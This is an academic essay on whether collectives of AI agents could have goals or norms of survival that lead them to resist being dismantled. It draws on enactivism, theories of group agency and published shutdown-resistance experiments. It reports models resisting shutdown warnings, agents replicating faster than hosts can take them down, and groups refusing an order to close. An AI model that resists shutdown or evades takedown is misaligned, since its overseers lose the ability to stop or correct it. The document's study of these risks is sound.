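Altman built simple agents of both types and placed them in a ten-by-ten grid with a goal square and a shutdown trap. For each of 100 steps, he recorded seven features, including the agent's position, its action, its reward and whether it was still alive. He fed the records to a quantum Boltzmann machine, a statistical model that uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer. The model encodes each record in eight hidden units. Altman divided these into two groups and calculated the entropy of one, which he treats as a measure of how strongly the groups are coupled. He expected higher entropy for agents that valued survival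 for its own sake, because he thought this goal would be more tightly integrated with everything else they did.

In the main experiment, with 30 runs per type, their average score was indeed higher by 0.381, and the full method separated the two types perfectly. When Altman varied how much weight an agent put on survival, the score tended to rise with the weight, with a correlation of 0.934.

But the method uses only the agents' behavior and rewards, so two agents with identical records would receive identical scores even if their goals differed. The result therefore shows that the two types left different records on this grid, and that a statistical model could detect the difference.

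There is also a problem with what the score means. Altman gives the energy of the hidden units as

H(v) = −Σⱼ aⱼ(v)hⱼ − Γ Σⱼ σⱼˣ

Here v is the input from the record, hⱼ is the state of hidden unit j, and aⱼ(v) is how strongly the input pushes that unit toward one state. The second sum is the quantum part, with strength Γ. No term connects one hidden unit with another, so for any given input the two groups are independent, and a group's entropy is the sum of its units' entropies. The score measures how uncertain the units' states are, so it cannot support Altman's claim that a final goal of survival is more tightly integrated.

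Altman reports several failures of the method. After training on the grid, it could not separate the two types in a one-dimensional corridor. It wrongly flagged between 40 and 75 percent of agents designed to mimic a final goal of survival. The difference in scores shrank from 0.863 on a ten-by-ten grid to 0.0025 on a fifty-by-fifty one. When he fed the records as text to DistilGPT2, a small language model, he found no useful difference in its internal activity. Nobody could use the method on a collective of language models yet.

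It would also leave out the enactive account. None of Altman's agents would run down if it stopped acting, so none has the precariousness that an enactive norm requires.

### Changing the system

Barandiaran and colleagues call their definition of agency "generative" because it describes the kind of organization that produces agency. Other definitions, they argue, rely on undefined ideas such as action or goal. To apply the generative definition to a collective, an investigator has to find out how its parts depend on one another. In a group of twelve agents, which has 12 × 11 = 132 one-way channels, the investigator could interrupt each channel in turn to see which agents fail, then interrupt several together in case one channel can substitute for another. If every agent kept running normally on its own, the group would not be an individual in the enactive sense, however well it defended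 itself.

Interventions can also show where self-regulation comes from. Suppose two translation services both stop three agents on the fourth day of a slump. In the first, a bookkeeper agent follows a fixed rule, while in the second, the agents work out the cut among themselves. Their records might be identical, but if the investigator removes the bookkeeper and repeats the slump, the first service keeps losing money until it closes. The second could lose any one of its agents and still cut its costs, which is better evidence that the regulation belongs to the collective as a whole.

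The owner could also replace the service's task with one that does not require any service to stay open, which should end resistance only if survival was a means. Continued resistance would be hard to interpret, because changing a language model's instructions may not remove goals it acquired in training. An end to resistance would be clearer evidence that survival had been a means, provided the service could still resist.

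Another option is to leave the service's goals alone and remove its need to maintain itself. The host would permanently cover the service's costs and restart every agent that fails. Only a self-maintainer would then lose its norm of survival, but its behavior might persist anyway, as Allport's rats kept scratching after the irritation was gone. The investigator would have to wait for a slump and see whether the service still cut its costs, even though the slump could no longer hurt it. If it did, it might only be acting out of habit.

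## Can a collective of AI systems meet the enactive conditions for agency?

Removing the translation service's need to maintain itself would be informative only if it had such a need in the first place. On the enactive account, that depends on whether the service is an individual, a source of activity, and a follower of norms that come from its own organization. When Barandiaran and colleagues tested these conditions, the one clear agent among their cases was a bacterium. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, apply the same conditions to groups, and separate three ideas that are easy to confuse:

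- A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact, whether or not they add up to an agent.
- A multi-system agent is an agent whose parts are not agents.
- A multi-agent agent is an agent whose parts are agents too. Stapleton and Froese reserve the term "collective agency" for this case.

When designers set the boundaries and goals of software "agents", neither the programs nor the group they form is an agent under the enactive definition. Stapleton and Froese think someone could in principle build programs whose interactions give rise to a genuine agent, though in 2015 they knew of no successful attempt. The result would still be a multi-system agent, not a collective agent in their sense. It would be enough for the enactive account of resistance, which requires the whole to have norms but requires nothing of its members.

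### Flocks, ant colonies and bodies

A well-known simulation from 1987 produces a flock from three rules: each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbors' velocity and stays close to the center. Stapleton and Froese allow that a flock may be an individual, since it forms itself without an onlooker's help, and they think it probably moves itself more than its surroundings move it. They conclude that it is not an agent, because it has no needs that come in degrees. Whether there is a flock depends only on whether the birds follow the rules. A flock also cannot save itself by working differently, because birds that followed other rules would no longer flock.

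This argument needs a small qualification. A flock can be tight or close to scattering, and the centering rule pulls stragglers back. But the birds always apply that rule in the same way, even when the flock is in danger of breaking up, so the flock maintains itself more like a candle flame than a bacterium.

An ant colony comes closer to meeting the conditions. Its food supply, its temperature and the threats it faces are properties of the whole colony, and they change what individual ants do in ways that keep the colony within its limits. Chemical markers distinguish members from strangers, and some ants specialize in guarding the boundary. Ants die defending the colony, cannot survive without it, and raise the next generation of its members. Stapleton and Froese note as a weakness that only behavior holds the colony together. The colony moves to a new site only in the sense that each ant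 goes there.

The cells of a human body may well be agents, but the body constrains them tightly and even makes some of them destroy themselves, so it is unclear whether they still follow norms of their own. Stapleton and Froese put flocks, colonies and bodies on a spectrum, with the colony near the middle as the clearest example of collective agency. They also warn against judging agency from a single moment, since a lizard that plays dead until a cat loses interest is an agent throughout, and plants look far more like agents in sped-up film. An AI collective might exchange thousands of messages in a minute and then wait a week for an order, so whether it is judged to be an agent could depend on the period observed.

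Agency in this sense does not imply a point of view. Stapleton and Froese hold that a subject also needs a specialized subsystem that monitors and regulates its internal processes, whose activity animals feel as emotion. They doubt that social interaction could supply one without a shared body. They discuss an experiment in which pairs of people had to find each other by touch alone in a simple virtual space. Each person could also bump into a fixed object and into one that copied the partner's movements without responding. Most pairs succeeded in most of the 15 trials, and people tended to report the clearest sense of their partner when both had found each other. Stapleton and Froese take this as evidence of a shared perspective, but each participant kept a separate point of view and no third subject emerged. If they are right, an AI collective could have norms even if there were no subject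 to whom those norms mattered.

### Groups with living members

Human groups might seem to show that a collective can be an agent without being alive. Tomczyk (2024) argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that some groups meet all three conditions. One of her examples of a group norm, borrowed from the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass, is waiting one's turn in a queue. The people in the queue and the relations between them produce this norm, which then guides each person's behavior, so nobody outside the queue has to impose it.

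Tomczyk holds that groups meet the conditions because their living members bring needs and initiative with them. A collective of programs has no such members, so her argument supports the case for AI collectives less than it first appears to. She leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment and does not rule out that one could someday qualify.

She also reports a dispute about what the parts of a group are. John Mingers objects that a group does not produce the people in it, who can leave when they like and belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had avoided this problem by treating communications as the parts of a social system. Each communication produces others, and the system is the continuing series. Mingers replies that Luhmann never explains how the series arises from what individual people do.

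Neither Luhmann nor Mingers was writing about software, but Luhmann's idea fits the translation service rather well. Its agents' messages prompt further messages, and the series would continue if the host replaced all twelve agents but end if the host cut the links. Mingers's objection also applies, since the messages come from language models that the service did not make. The service may still meet the condition of individuality, however. Stapleton and Froese point out that a system has to generate its own components to be autopoietic, but individuality requires only a broader kind of autonomy, in which the system's processes depend on one another.

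### Where the service ends

Tomczyk says that artificial systems have no boundaries of their own because their designers always set those boundaries. The owner of the translation service, for example, decided that it should have twelve agents. But a designer's list of members could still match a group that maintains itself, depending on what keeps the agents running.

Suppose that each agent has a 10 percent chance of crashing on any given day and stays down until another agent restarts it. If the host cut all the links, the expected number still running after ten days would be

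12 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 4.2

and after thirty days there would probably be none. Linked agents would restart one another and stay at about twelve. Each agent would then tend to run down on its own and would depend on the rest, which is roughly what individuality requires. Now suppose that the host's software restarts crashed agents. The links still help with translation, but the agents no longer need one another to keep running. The same twelve agents could therefore form an individual at one hosting company and a mere list at another.

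Members of a collective can also depend on one another for what they can do. Stapleton and Froese describe simulated robots with one artificial neuron each. A single neuron of that kind is mathematically unable to oscillate alone, but the robots' neurons oscillated while the robots interacted, so the oscillation was a property of the pair. Neither robot needed the other to continue existing, however, so this kind of dependence is not enough for precariousness.

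Observers have some freedom in where they draw a system's boundary. In Barandiaran and colleagues' example, a kitten warmed by its mother is not the source of its own activity. Tomczyk cites Fred Cummins's reply that the kitten and its mother, taken as one system, do regulate the kitten's temperature. By the same reasoning, an owner who tops up the reserve could count as part of the translation service. The enlarged service would be a better candidate for agency, but only because it included a person who did the regulating.

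A designer could try to build a boundary that nobody can redraw. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, describes a software agent on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers check independently. The agent is a small neural network whose 416 weights are derived from a secret key. At each step, the blockchain checks that the weights still match the key. When Suzuki substituted a different network, the blockchain rejected it. He calls this individuality only in a deliberately limited sense, because the key makes the agent identifiable over time but does not make it produce or maintain itself. Keys could mark the members of a collective much as chemical markers do for ants, but the collective would still have to maintain those members.

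### Setting its own prices

The condition that an agent be a source of activity is probably the easiest for the translation service to meet. If its owner sends it documents and fixes the price, the service mostly reacts. Suppose instead that it sets its own price and raises it when its reserve is falling. At an income of 70 credits a day, from 70 documents at one credit each, it raises the price to 1.4 credits and loses four orders a day. Its income is then

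66 × 1.4 = 92.4 credits

which covers its costs of 90. The service's own state has changed the terms on which it deals with customers, and this is what Barandiaran and colleagues mean by modulation. A contract that raised the price every January would not qualify, because the change would have nothing to do with how the service was doing.

Suzuki also treats this condition as comparatively easy for blockchain agents to meet, since they can issue transactions themselves. He adds that the fuller version requires an environment that does not cooperate, but in his system a cooperative partner supplied the responses. Customers who can take their documents elsewhere would be a better test.

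### Whose norm is a positive reserve?

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask two questions about norms in AI: whether a system can evaluate its own behavior, and whether the criteria come from the system or from outside. The translation service can evaluate at least some of what it does, because it can compare its income with its costs, but it is much less clear that this criterion is its own.

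Suzuki's agent has the same type of criterion. Each step costs it 10,000 lamports, a small unit of the blockchain's currency, and the program allows the next step only if the balance is above 10 million. The agent started its longest run with 12 million and had 10.32 million left after 168 steps, enough for another 32. When Suzuki drained a different agent's account below the limit, the blockchain rejected that agent's next step.

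Suzuki does not count this limit as the agent's own norm. He argues that the agent would have to produce the organization whose survival sets the norm, and a stopping rule imposed from outside doesn't make it do so. Making the rule permanent would not help. In August 2026 Suzuki irrevocably gave up the power to alter the programs, but this did not make them the agent's own work.

A norm can be a system's own even if the system did not choose it, as with bacteria's need for sugar. A more useful test is what stops working when the system fails to meet the norm. When a cell runs out of energy, the processes that make it up stop working. But when the translation service's reserve reaches zero, everything in it still works until the host deletes it, so keeping a positive reserve seems to be the host's norm rather than the service's.

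The service also needs electricity and working chips, and the host cannot remove that need, just as a zookeeper can decide whether an animal eats but not whether it needs food. The best candidate for a norm of the service's own is keeping its agents powered, running and in contact, and money would matter only as a means to this. No published work seems to make this distinction, and an obvious objection is that a program without power usually comes to no harm.

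### Restoring from a backup

A bacterium cannot be revived after it dies, but the translation service's owner can restart it later if they have saved its files. If stopping the service causes no irreversible change, the service may not be precarious, in which case it has no enactive norm to survive.

The definition of precariousness gives enactivists a partial answer to the objection about backups. In a passage by Di Paolo and Thompson that Tomczyk quotes, a process in a precarious network "will stop or run down" without the support of the others. A process that would stop without that support meets this condition even if it could be restarted later. The enactive account concerns running processes, which may depend on one another from minute to minute even when their files are safe. Similarly, fertility clinics freeze embryos and thaw them years later, and nobody concludes that an embryo's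 metabolism was never precarious. The comparison is limited because a frozen embryo is a single thing, whereas one backup could start five translation services with equal claims to be the original.

Christov-Moore and colleagues instead call an ending "agent-relative". Outsiders may be able to restore parts of a system, but from the agent's own standpoint, its ability to act, recover or influence anything has dropped to zero. This is right about what the agent can do for itself, since the translation service cannot restart itself once all its agents are off, even if its owner has copies on disk.

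But they also define a terminal state as one after which the agent's model of the world contains no continuation, and from which no external reset brings the agent back. If an owner restores a service every Monday and the service's model includes this, neither condition is met. Their reply therefore works best where the agent's model doesn't include restoration or where restoration is unlikely. It is weak for a collective with routine backups.

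Who keeps the backups probably matters too. If the owner does, the service is in the kitten's position. But the agents might instead spend three credits a day storing copies with a second host, check that the copies work, and arrange for one to start if the original stops responding. The copies are then part of how the service keeps itself going, and it would lose that protection if it neglected them.

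Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an extreme version, in which an agent treats every machine as disposable and survives as a line of copies. The line lasts as long as

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

meaning that new copies start faster than anyone shuts old ones down. If hosts remove two copies a week and the agent starts three, the line grows. If it has ten copies and stops making new ones, it is gone in five weeks. The danger now applies to the line instead of the single copy, so copying has not removed precariousness, at least while somebody keeps taking copies down. If nobody does, the copies could sit safely on their machines without doing anything.

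Kiefer would reject all of this, because he argues that real motivation requires "mortal" computation, in which the software dies with its hardware. In a digital computer, the pattern that carries information has no essential connection to the electricity that carries the pattern. He compares it to a sign made of burning letters, where anything else that glowed could replace the fire. In a brain, on his view, the physical activity and the thinking are the same process at different scales, so nobody could extract the thinking and store it.

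This requirement is much stricter than the three conditions, and it seems to exclude law firms as well as computers. A law firm's rules and records would survive a complete change of staff and premises, yet Tomczyk thinks groups of this general kind can be agents. Kiefer is also writing about desire and value, and a system might have a standard of failure without either. His argument gives a serious reason to doubt that a digital collective could care about its survival, but a weaker reason to think that nothing could count as failure for it.

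### Patterns that repair themselves

Growing neural cellular automata come closer than most programs to being a group whose members keep the whole intact. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* describes experiments in which about 500 live cells on a 72-by-72 grid formed a picture of a lizard, though each cell could sense only its immediate neighbors. The researchers erased the cells within five pixels of a chosen point and let the picture repair itself, but they blocked every small update outside a circle around the erased area.

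Repair was significantly worse with circles of up to 13 pixels in radius. The effect disappeared at 14 pixels, where the circle contained about 74 percent of the live cells. The researchers excluded one of the eight models they trained from this comparison because it failed to recover from such damage even without blocking. Including it did not change the radius at which the effect disappeared.

So repair in this system depends on activity across most of the picture, and no single cell controls it. This is some evidence of regulation by the whole, which Barandiaran and colleagues require, though it is not very surprising because the blocked updates made up most of what the cells normally do. The norm still seems to come from the researchers, who damaged the picture during training so that the network would learn to repair it. If the cells had instead settled into a stable blob and repaired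 that, they would have maintained themselves just as well but failed to meet the training objective.

Habits are another possible case. In one computer model, a simple robot's sensors and motors interact with a medium that the robot's activity reshapes, and patterns of sensing and moving can keep themselves going. The modeler argues that some of these patterns, rather than the robot, are individuals by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, and that they adapt to changes in their surroundings in ways that help them persist. Similarly, a routine of checking one another's work might sustain itself in the translation service even if the service as a whole did not qualify as an individual. The routine, rather than the service, would then resist interference, and the agents might defend it against a new manager while letting the owner close the service.

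### Agents that pay for their own computing

Several recent projects make an AI agent's operation depend on its having money. In simulations such as *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents spend units of energy on every call to a model and drop out when they have none left. Other projects use real accounts. The Automaton, a free template from the Conway project, monitors its wallet alongside its tasks. According to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, it economizes when the balance is low, and its loop stops when the balance reaches zero. This is close to Di Paolo's description of adaptivity, although the template's designers chose both the danger and the response. The project's creator, Sigil, defines an automaton as an agent that needs no human operator and stops existing if it cannot pay, though an update from Sigil on the same page discusses buying more servers for the agents to run on.

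Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, built a system more like a collective. It combines a language model that keeps no memory between calls with separate processes for memory, perception and evaluation, and a "metabolism" based on a budget. If the whole were an agent, it would be a multi-system agent in Stapleton and Froese's terms. Masumori and colleagues hold that the budget makes persistence normative. Suzuki denies this of his own, fairly similar system. He seems to have the better case, because a budget gives a system a reason to economize only if someone has built it to respond to budgets.

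Few of these agents appear to earn enough to cover their costs. A blog called samiopenlife, written in the voice of an AI agent, reports its finances over 79 days on a budget of about $30 a day. The agent spent $2,370 and earned $50, about 2 percent of its costs. All five of its sources of income failed within the first 40 days, including a publishing platform that suspended its account and a job market that rejected every bid. Someone else must have covered the remaining $2,320, so this agent is in the same position as the kitten.

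Depending on paying customers does not by itself rule out agency. Bees depend on flowers and are still agents, and customers can likewise be part of a collective's environment. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a platform where populations of AI agents operate through social media and blockchain markets and are selected by market conditions and public attention. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, study it as an open-ended experiment in evolution. People who give these agents attention supply something like food, whereas people who supply servers, keys or an allowance do part of the agents' maintenance for them. Suzuki's operator did nearly all of the agent's maintenance. He provided its currency, which was test money with no value, ran the computations that proved each step valid, and held the key that certified its inputs. If he had stopped doing any of this,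 the agent would have stopped.

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue covers its costs, including computing, tools, storage, transaction fees and failed attempts. The translation service meets this condition because it expects to earn 100 credits and spend 90. But it remains at the second of their four levels of independence because its host can shut it down however much money it has. To reach the third level, it would have to replicate across hosts, and to reach the fourth, it would have to be able to revise its own strategies and code.

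In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They cited the Remote Labor Index, a test on real freelance projects, where a leading agent had completed 2.5 percent of projects to a professional standard in 2025. An agent that completes projects can also still lose money. If it spent $20 on every attempt and was paid only for work that passed, it would need $800 per accepted project to break even at a 2.5 percent pass rate, and $50 at a 40 percent pass rate. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and costs together.

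Even an agent at Qu and colleagues' fourth level would not automatically have norms of its own. They expect that developers will at first prefer arrangements in which copies of an agent share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. A shared wallet would give the collective a common reserve, but the developer could also empty it. Such a collective could pay all its own bills and still work toward a goal its developer had chosen.

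## Can a collective have a goal that its own survival serves?

A developer usually gives a collective a goal by writing instructions for its members, so the goal may belong to the members and not to the collective. In the translation service, each of the twelve agents might have its own goal, all twelve might share one, or the service might have a goal that is not simply theirs. On the instrumental account, survival is useful only to something with a goal that survival serves, so in the first two cases the service's survival matters only insofar as it helps the agents. None of the three cases requires the service to meet the enactive conditions for agency, because the instrumental account uses Omohundro's looser sense of "agent".

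### Members with their own goals

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) distinguishes having a role from having an objective. In a team that writes code, a planner, an executor and a reviewer have different roles but no objectives of their own. Each trader in a market tries to maximize its own profit, and may ignore or undermine whatever the market is supposed to achieve. The traders all have the same kind of goal, but they don't share a goal, because one trader's gain can be another's loss.

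Suppose each translation agent wants to complete as many of its own tasks as possible. Inside the service, one agent completes 50 a day. If the host broke up the service and redeployed that agent, it would complete 55, perhaps because it would no longer spend time helping the others. The agent therefore has reason to favor the breakup, even if the service is halfway through a legal encyclopedia that only the whole team could finish. A delay could change this. If redeployment took the agent offline for ten days, it would lose 500 tasks, and at five extra tasks a day it would need another 100 days to make up for them.

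Another agent might only check the team's translations and have no work outside the service, so it has reason to resist. Whether the collective resists then depends on how many agents are better off inside it and on what those agents control. Michels similarly thought that a party's survival mattered to the officials who lived off it. If the checker blocked a translator's shutdown, this would be peer-preservation, but the checker would be doing it for its own ends.

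The instrumental account applies to each of these agents separately. It can explain why a particular collective resists being dismantled, but it doesn't give us reason to expect that collectives in general will, because members who would do better elsewhere have no reason to keep the collective together.

### A shared goal

Suppose instead that all twelve agents want as many documents as possible to be translated, no matter who translates them. Since they translate more as a team than separately, each agent has a reason to keep the service together. An agent that could translate more elsewhere would still stay if leaving would reduce the others' output by more than it increased its own.

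This explanation doesn't require the collective to be a group agent. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) makes the same point about people. When workers go on strike or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, the agents are still the individuals, even if they share certain intentions. Someone trying to dismantle the service may have as much trouble with twelve agents that share an aim as with a single agent made up of twelve parts.

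But agents that share a goal can disagree about what serves it. Some might think an order to close is a forgery, while others might think the work is done anyway. The service's response then depends on how it combines their judgments into one decision.

### A refusal that most members oppose

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed a theory that some organized groups are agents in their own right, with beliefs and goals that can differ from their members'. Part of the case for it comes from what can happen when a group votes.

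Suppose three agents, A, B and C, decide for the service whether to obey an order to close. They agree that it should close if the order is authentic or if its task is finished. Either ground is enough. They judge the matter as follows:

| Agent | Is the order authentic? | Is the task finished? | Should the service close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | No |
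| Majority | No | No | Yes |

If the agents vote directly on closing, the service closes by two votes to one. If they vote on each ground for closing and derive the decision from those votes, they reject both grounds by two to one, and the service refuses to close. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) discusses a court case with the same pattern, taken from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. The court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess.

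A group can even overrule all of its members. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers each oppose giving up a pay raise to buy safety equipment. But majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the equipment would work and that the lost pay is bearable, so voting on each ground separately commits the group to giving up the raise. The translation service could likewise refuse to close even though all three of its agents favored closing. Suppose a successor being ready were a third sufficient ground for closing, and each agent accepted a different ground. Each ground would then lose by two votes to one, and the service would stay open.

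Such mismatches need not be rare. With the original two grounds, suppose that each agent has a 30 percent chance of accepting each ground, independently of everything else. The chance that the service refuses although most of the three agents favor closing is

6 × (0.3 × 0.7) × (0.7 × 0.3) × (0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.13

There are six ways to choose which agent accepts only the first ground and which accepts only the second. Under this rule, the service cannot close when most of the agents favor refusing, because any majority that accepts a ground also favors closing. If closing required both grounds, the service could close when most of the agents favored refusing, but it could not refuse when most of them favored closing.

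Nothing in the example wants to survive. An observer would see the group resist shutdown, but the cause would be the voting rule. A group whose decisions differ from its members' opinions may still have no goal of its own.

Pettit thinks groups with a purpose will generally vote on grounds, or do something like it, because they have to be consistent over time. He imagines a political party that decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September, a majority might favor spending more on everything else too. The party would lose its credibility if it did this, so it has to let its earlier decisions settle some of its later ones. It can sometimes revise an earlier decision instead, but not routinely.

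The translation service would have a similar problem if it decided on Monday that the order was a forgery, on Wednesday that the work was unfinished, and on Friday that it should close. It has no voters to lose, but its agents might read all three decisions in the log and act on different ones.

### From a decision to a goal

List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. He suggests that group agents are AI systems whose hardware is social instead of electronic. A collective of AI agents would combine electronic members with a social organization. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI agents could form group agents such as fully automated corporations, and that these might emerge from markets for AI services without anyone planning them.

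The translation service could resist dismantling for the sake of its goal only if its decision procedure kept serving the same goal as circumstances changed. If it translated one week and labeled images the next, depending only on which agents voted, its survival would not serve any particular goal. Its agents wouldn't have to agree, however. List allows for deep conflicts within a group agent, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

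The service would also need control over its members. A and B think it should close, and they could stop working. *Five elements of group agency* (2025) requires members to follow the guidance of an authorized spokesperson or a voice the group has constructed, so that the group can make commitments and honor them. Agents built to follow instructions might follow such guidance more reliably than employees. But an agent that understood the voting rule could exploit it. If A voted that the task was finished, although it believed otherwise, that ground would pass by two votes to one and the service would close.

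Finally, the service would have to represent its own survival and what would happen to its goal if it closed. Pettit points out that a group has no perception or memory of its own and relies on what its members register. Its judgments also tend to stay within the narrow domain of its purpose. If the service only voted on questions about translation, it might never consider how closing would affect its work, even if all its agents had read the closure notice. It could then act on its goal when assigning documents but not when someone was dismantling it.

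Pettit adds that a group's judgments are typically yes or no, which would make it hard for the group to weigh a small chance of successful resistance. Software agents could average their estimates instead, but this can also produce a refusal that most of them oppose. Suppose again that resistance is worthwhile only above a 10 percent chance of success. If two agents put the chance at 5 percent and the third at 30 percent, the average is about 13 percent, so the service resists even though two of the three agents would have complied.

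AI agents can at least state a collective interest. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) describes agents who recognized official roles and issued prescriptions in the name of such an interest on a shared message board. It notes that philosophers usually require much more than coordination for group agency. Still, a shared text could record what the group would lose if it ended.

### What groups of language models do

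Most of the experimental evidence concerns coordination. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten agents played a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted the same way, the total could swing back and forth past the target.

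Riedl ran 600 groups of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A third received plain instructions, a third also received personas, and a third received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of his measures of coordination was

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is the information that one quantity gives about another. S is positive if the group's present error predicts its next one better than the agents' guesses do when one takes each guess separately and adds up the results. The idea is easier to see with two coins. Neither coin alone tells you whether the two match, but both together do.

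After a correction for bias, S was above zero under all three sets of instructions. But this evidence comes from pooling the groups. Only about 3.5 percent of them gave a significant result individually, less than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. Stable coordination appeared only when the agents were told to think about one another. Even then, three agents together predicted the group's next error no better than the best pair among them, which Riedl attributes to all the agents aligning with the same feedback. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions, and he did not test whether a group does better than a single agent.

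Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose as a general criterion that a group's behavior is emergent only if its members jointly carry information about the outcome that they don't carry separately. The failure of one member can destroy this joint information, whereas information that several members duplicate is robust. Members that behave identically can only duplicate one another. Twelve identical copies of a translator would therefore be easy to replace, but by this criterion they would hardly be a collective in any interesting sense.

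None of this yet amounts to a group goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes emergent goals from emergent capabilities. Riedl's results concern how agents coordinate on a target the experimenter gave them.

Groups can also reach outcomes that their members initially disfavor. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations in which pairs of agents repeatedly chose between two words and scored points for matching. The agents chose according to probabilities extracted from four language models. With Meta's Llama 3.1, single agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, populations that reached agreement always chose the same word.

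What the group does here differs from what its members prefer. But reaching the same end state from different starting points does not by itself show that the group has a goal, since a marble also ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever one drops it. *Five elements of group agency* requires a group to act flexibly in pursuit of its goals. The word game does not test whether a population would find another way to reach its usual word if someone blocked the first one.

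Members can also change one another's judgments. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others. All six found the harm more acceptable in groups of two or three than alone. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the majority's influence was generally as strong or stronger, while the agents' bias toward one opinion tended to weaken. The assumption behind the 13 percent figure, that the three voting agents judge independently, now looks unrealistic. If A heard the other two reject the order as a forgery, it might change its mind, and a majority would then support the service's refusal.

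### Is the group's goal only a description?

*Groups as fictional agents* (2025) argues that group agency can be a useful fiction, but that the real agents are individuals. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, considers List and Pettit's arguments merely pragmatic and prefers to describe groups as interdependent individuals acting in sync. Some evidence from human groups supports this view. *Accounting for groups* examines how a powerful international regulatory board reaches its judgments, and concludes that what looks like an irreducible group agent may prove reducible on closer inspection. A's insincere vote is a similar case, because it would be true to say that the service decided to close, but this would not explain why.

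List replies that if the best explanation of a group's behavior has to treat the group as an agent, we are provisionally justified in believing that it is one. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behavior.

One example from Jørgensen and colleagues is a learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the true reward. Neither part aims to maximize that reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the whole system can be accurately modeled as a single agent that does. This is probably the clearest case of a system having a goal that none of its parts has.

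They also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent. They compared their prediction errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original pollution level.

| How each country decides | Change in error compared with the baseline |
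|---|---|
| A rule that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 9.3% higher |

Whether it helped to treat a country as an agent therefore depended on how it combined its citizens' votes.

Prediction is also too easy if the supposed goal ranks every outcome equally, because anything then counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore count agency as non-trivial only if behavior changes with the circumstances. List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, but not as what agency consists in.

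For dismantling, this dispute matters less than the range of situations in which the description works. A description that predicts how the translation service assigns documents might fail once someone starts taking the service apart. In the simulation, the researchers changed what citizens wanted but kept each country's voting system, whereas dismantling can remove the voting system itself. If the host cut the links between A, B and C before giving the order to close, there would be no vote on the grounds, and A and B would each comply.

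## What do experiments on AI models show?

Whether A and B would comply after the host cut their links depends on how each agent behaves alone. Most experiments on shutdown resistance test similar behavior by giving a language model a job, letting it find out that someone is about to switch it off, and recording what it does. The translation service would consist of such models, so their tendencies matter even if the service as a whole has no goals or norms.

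### Math problems with a shutdown warning

Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of math problems and to request each new problem with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The instrumental account also predicts that models in this position would resist.

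When the user's message told the three models to accept shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2 percent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent. Grok 4's rate was 67 percent when the message added that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task, and fell to 2 percent only when the message put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Schlatter and colleagues also varied where the instruction appeared, which may be why they report rates of up to 97 percent for some models despite an explicit instruction.

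Researchers at Google DeepMind ran each version of a similar test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure: the model complied only if it immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Looking around first or trying to submit its answers early counted as a failure.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| The warning comes as a surprise | 7% |
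| The instructions mention a possible warning and ask the model to comply | 84% |
| The instructions put shutdown above everything else and explain how to comply | 100% |
| The instructions also say that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after the model has finished its task | 100% |

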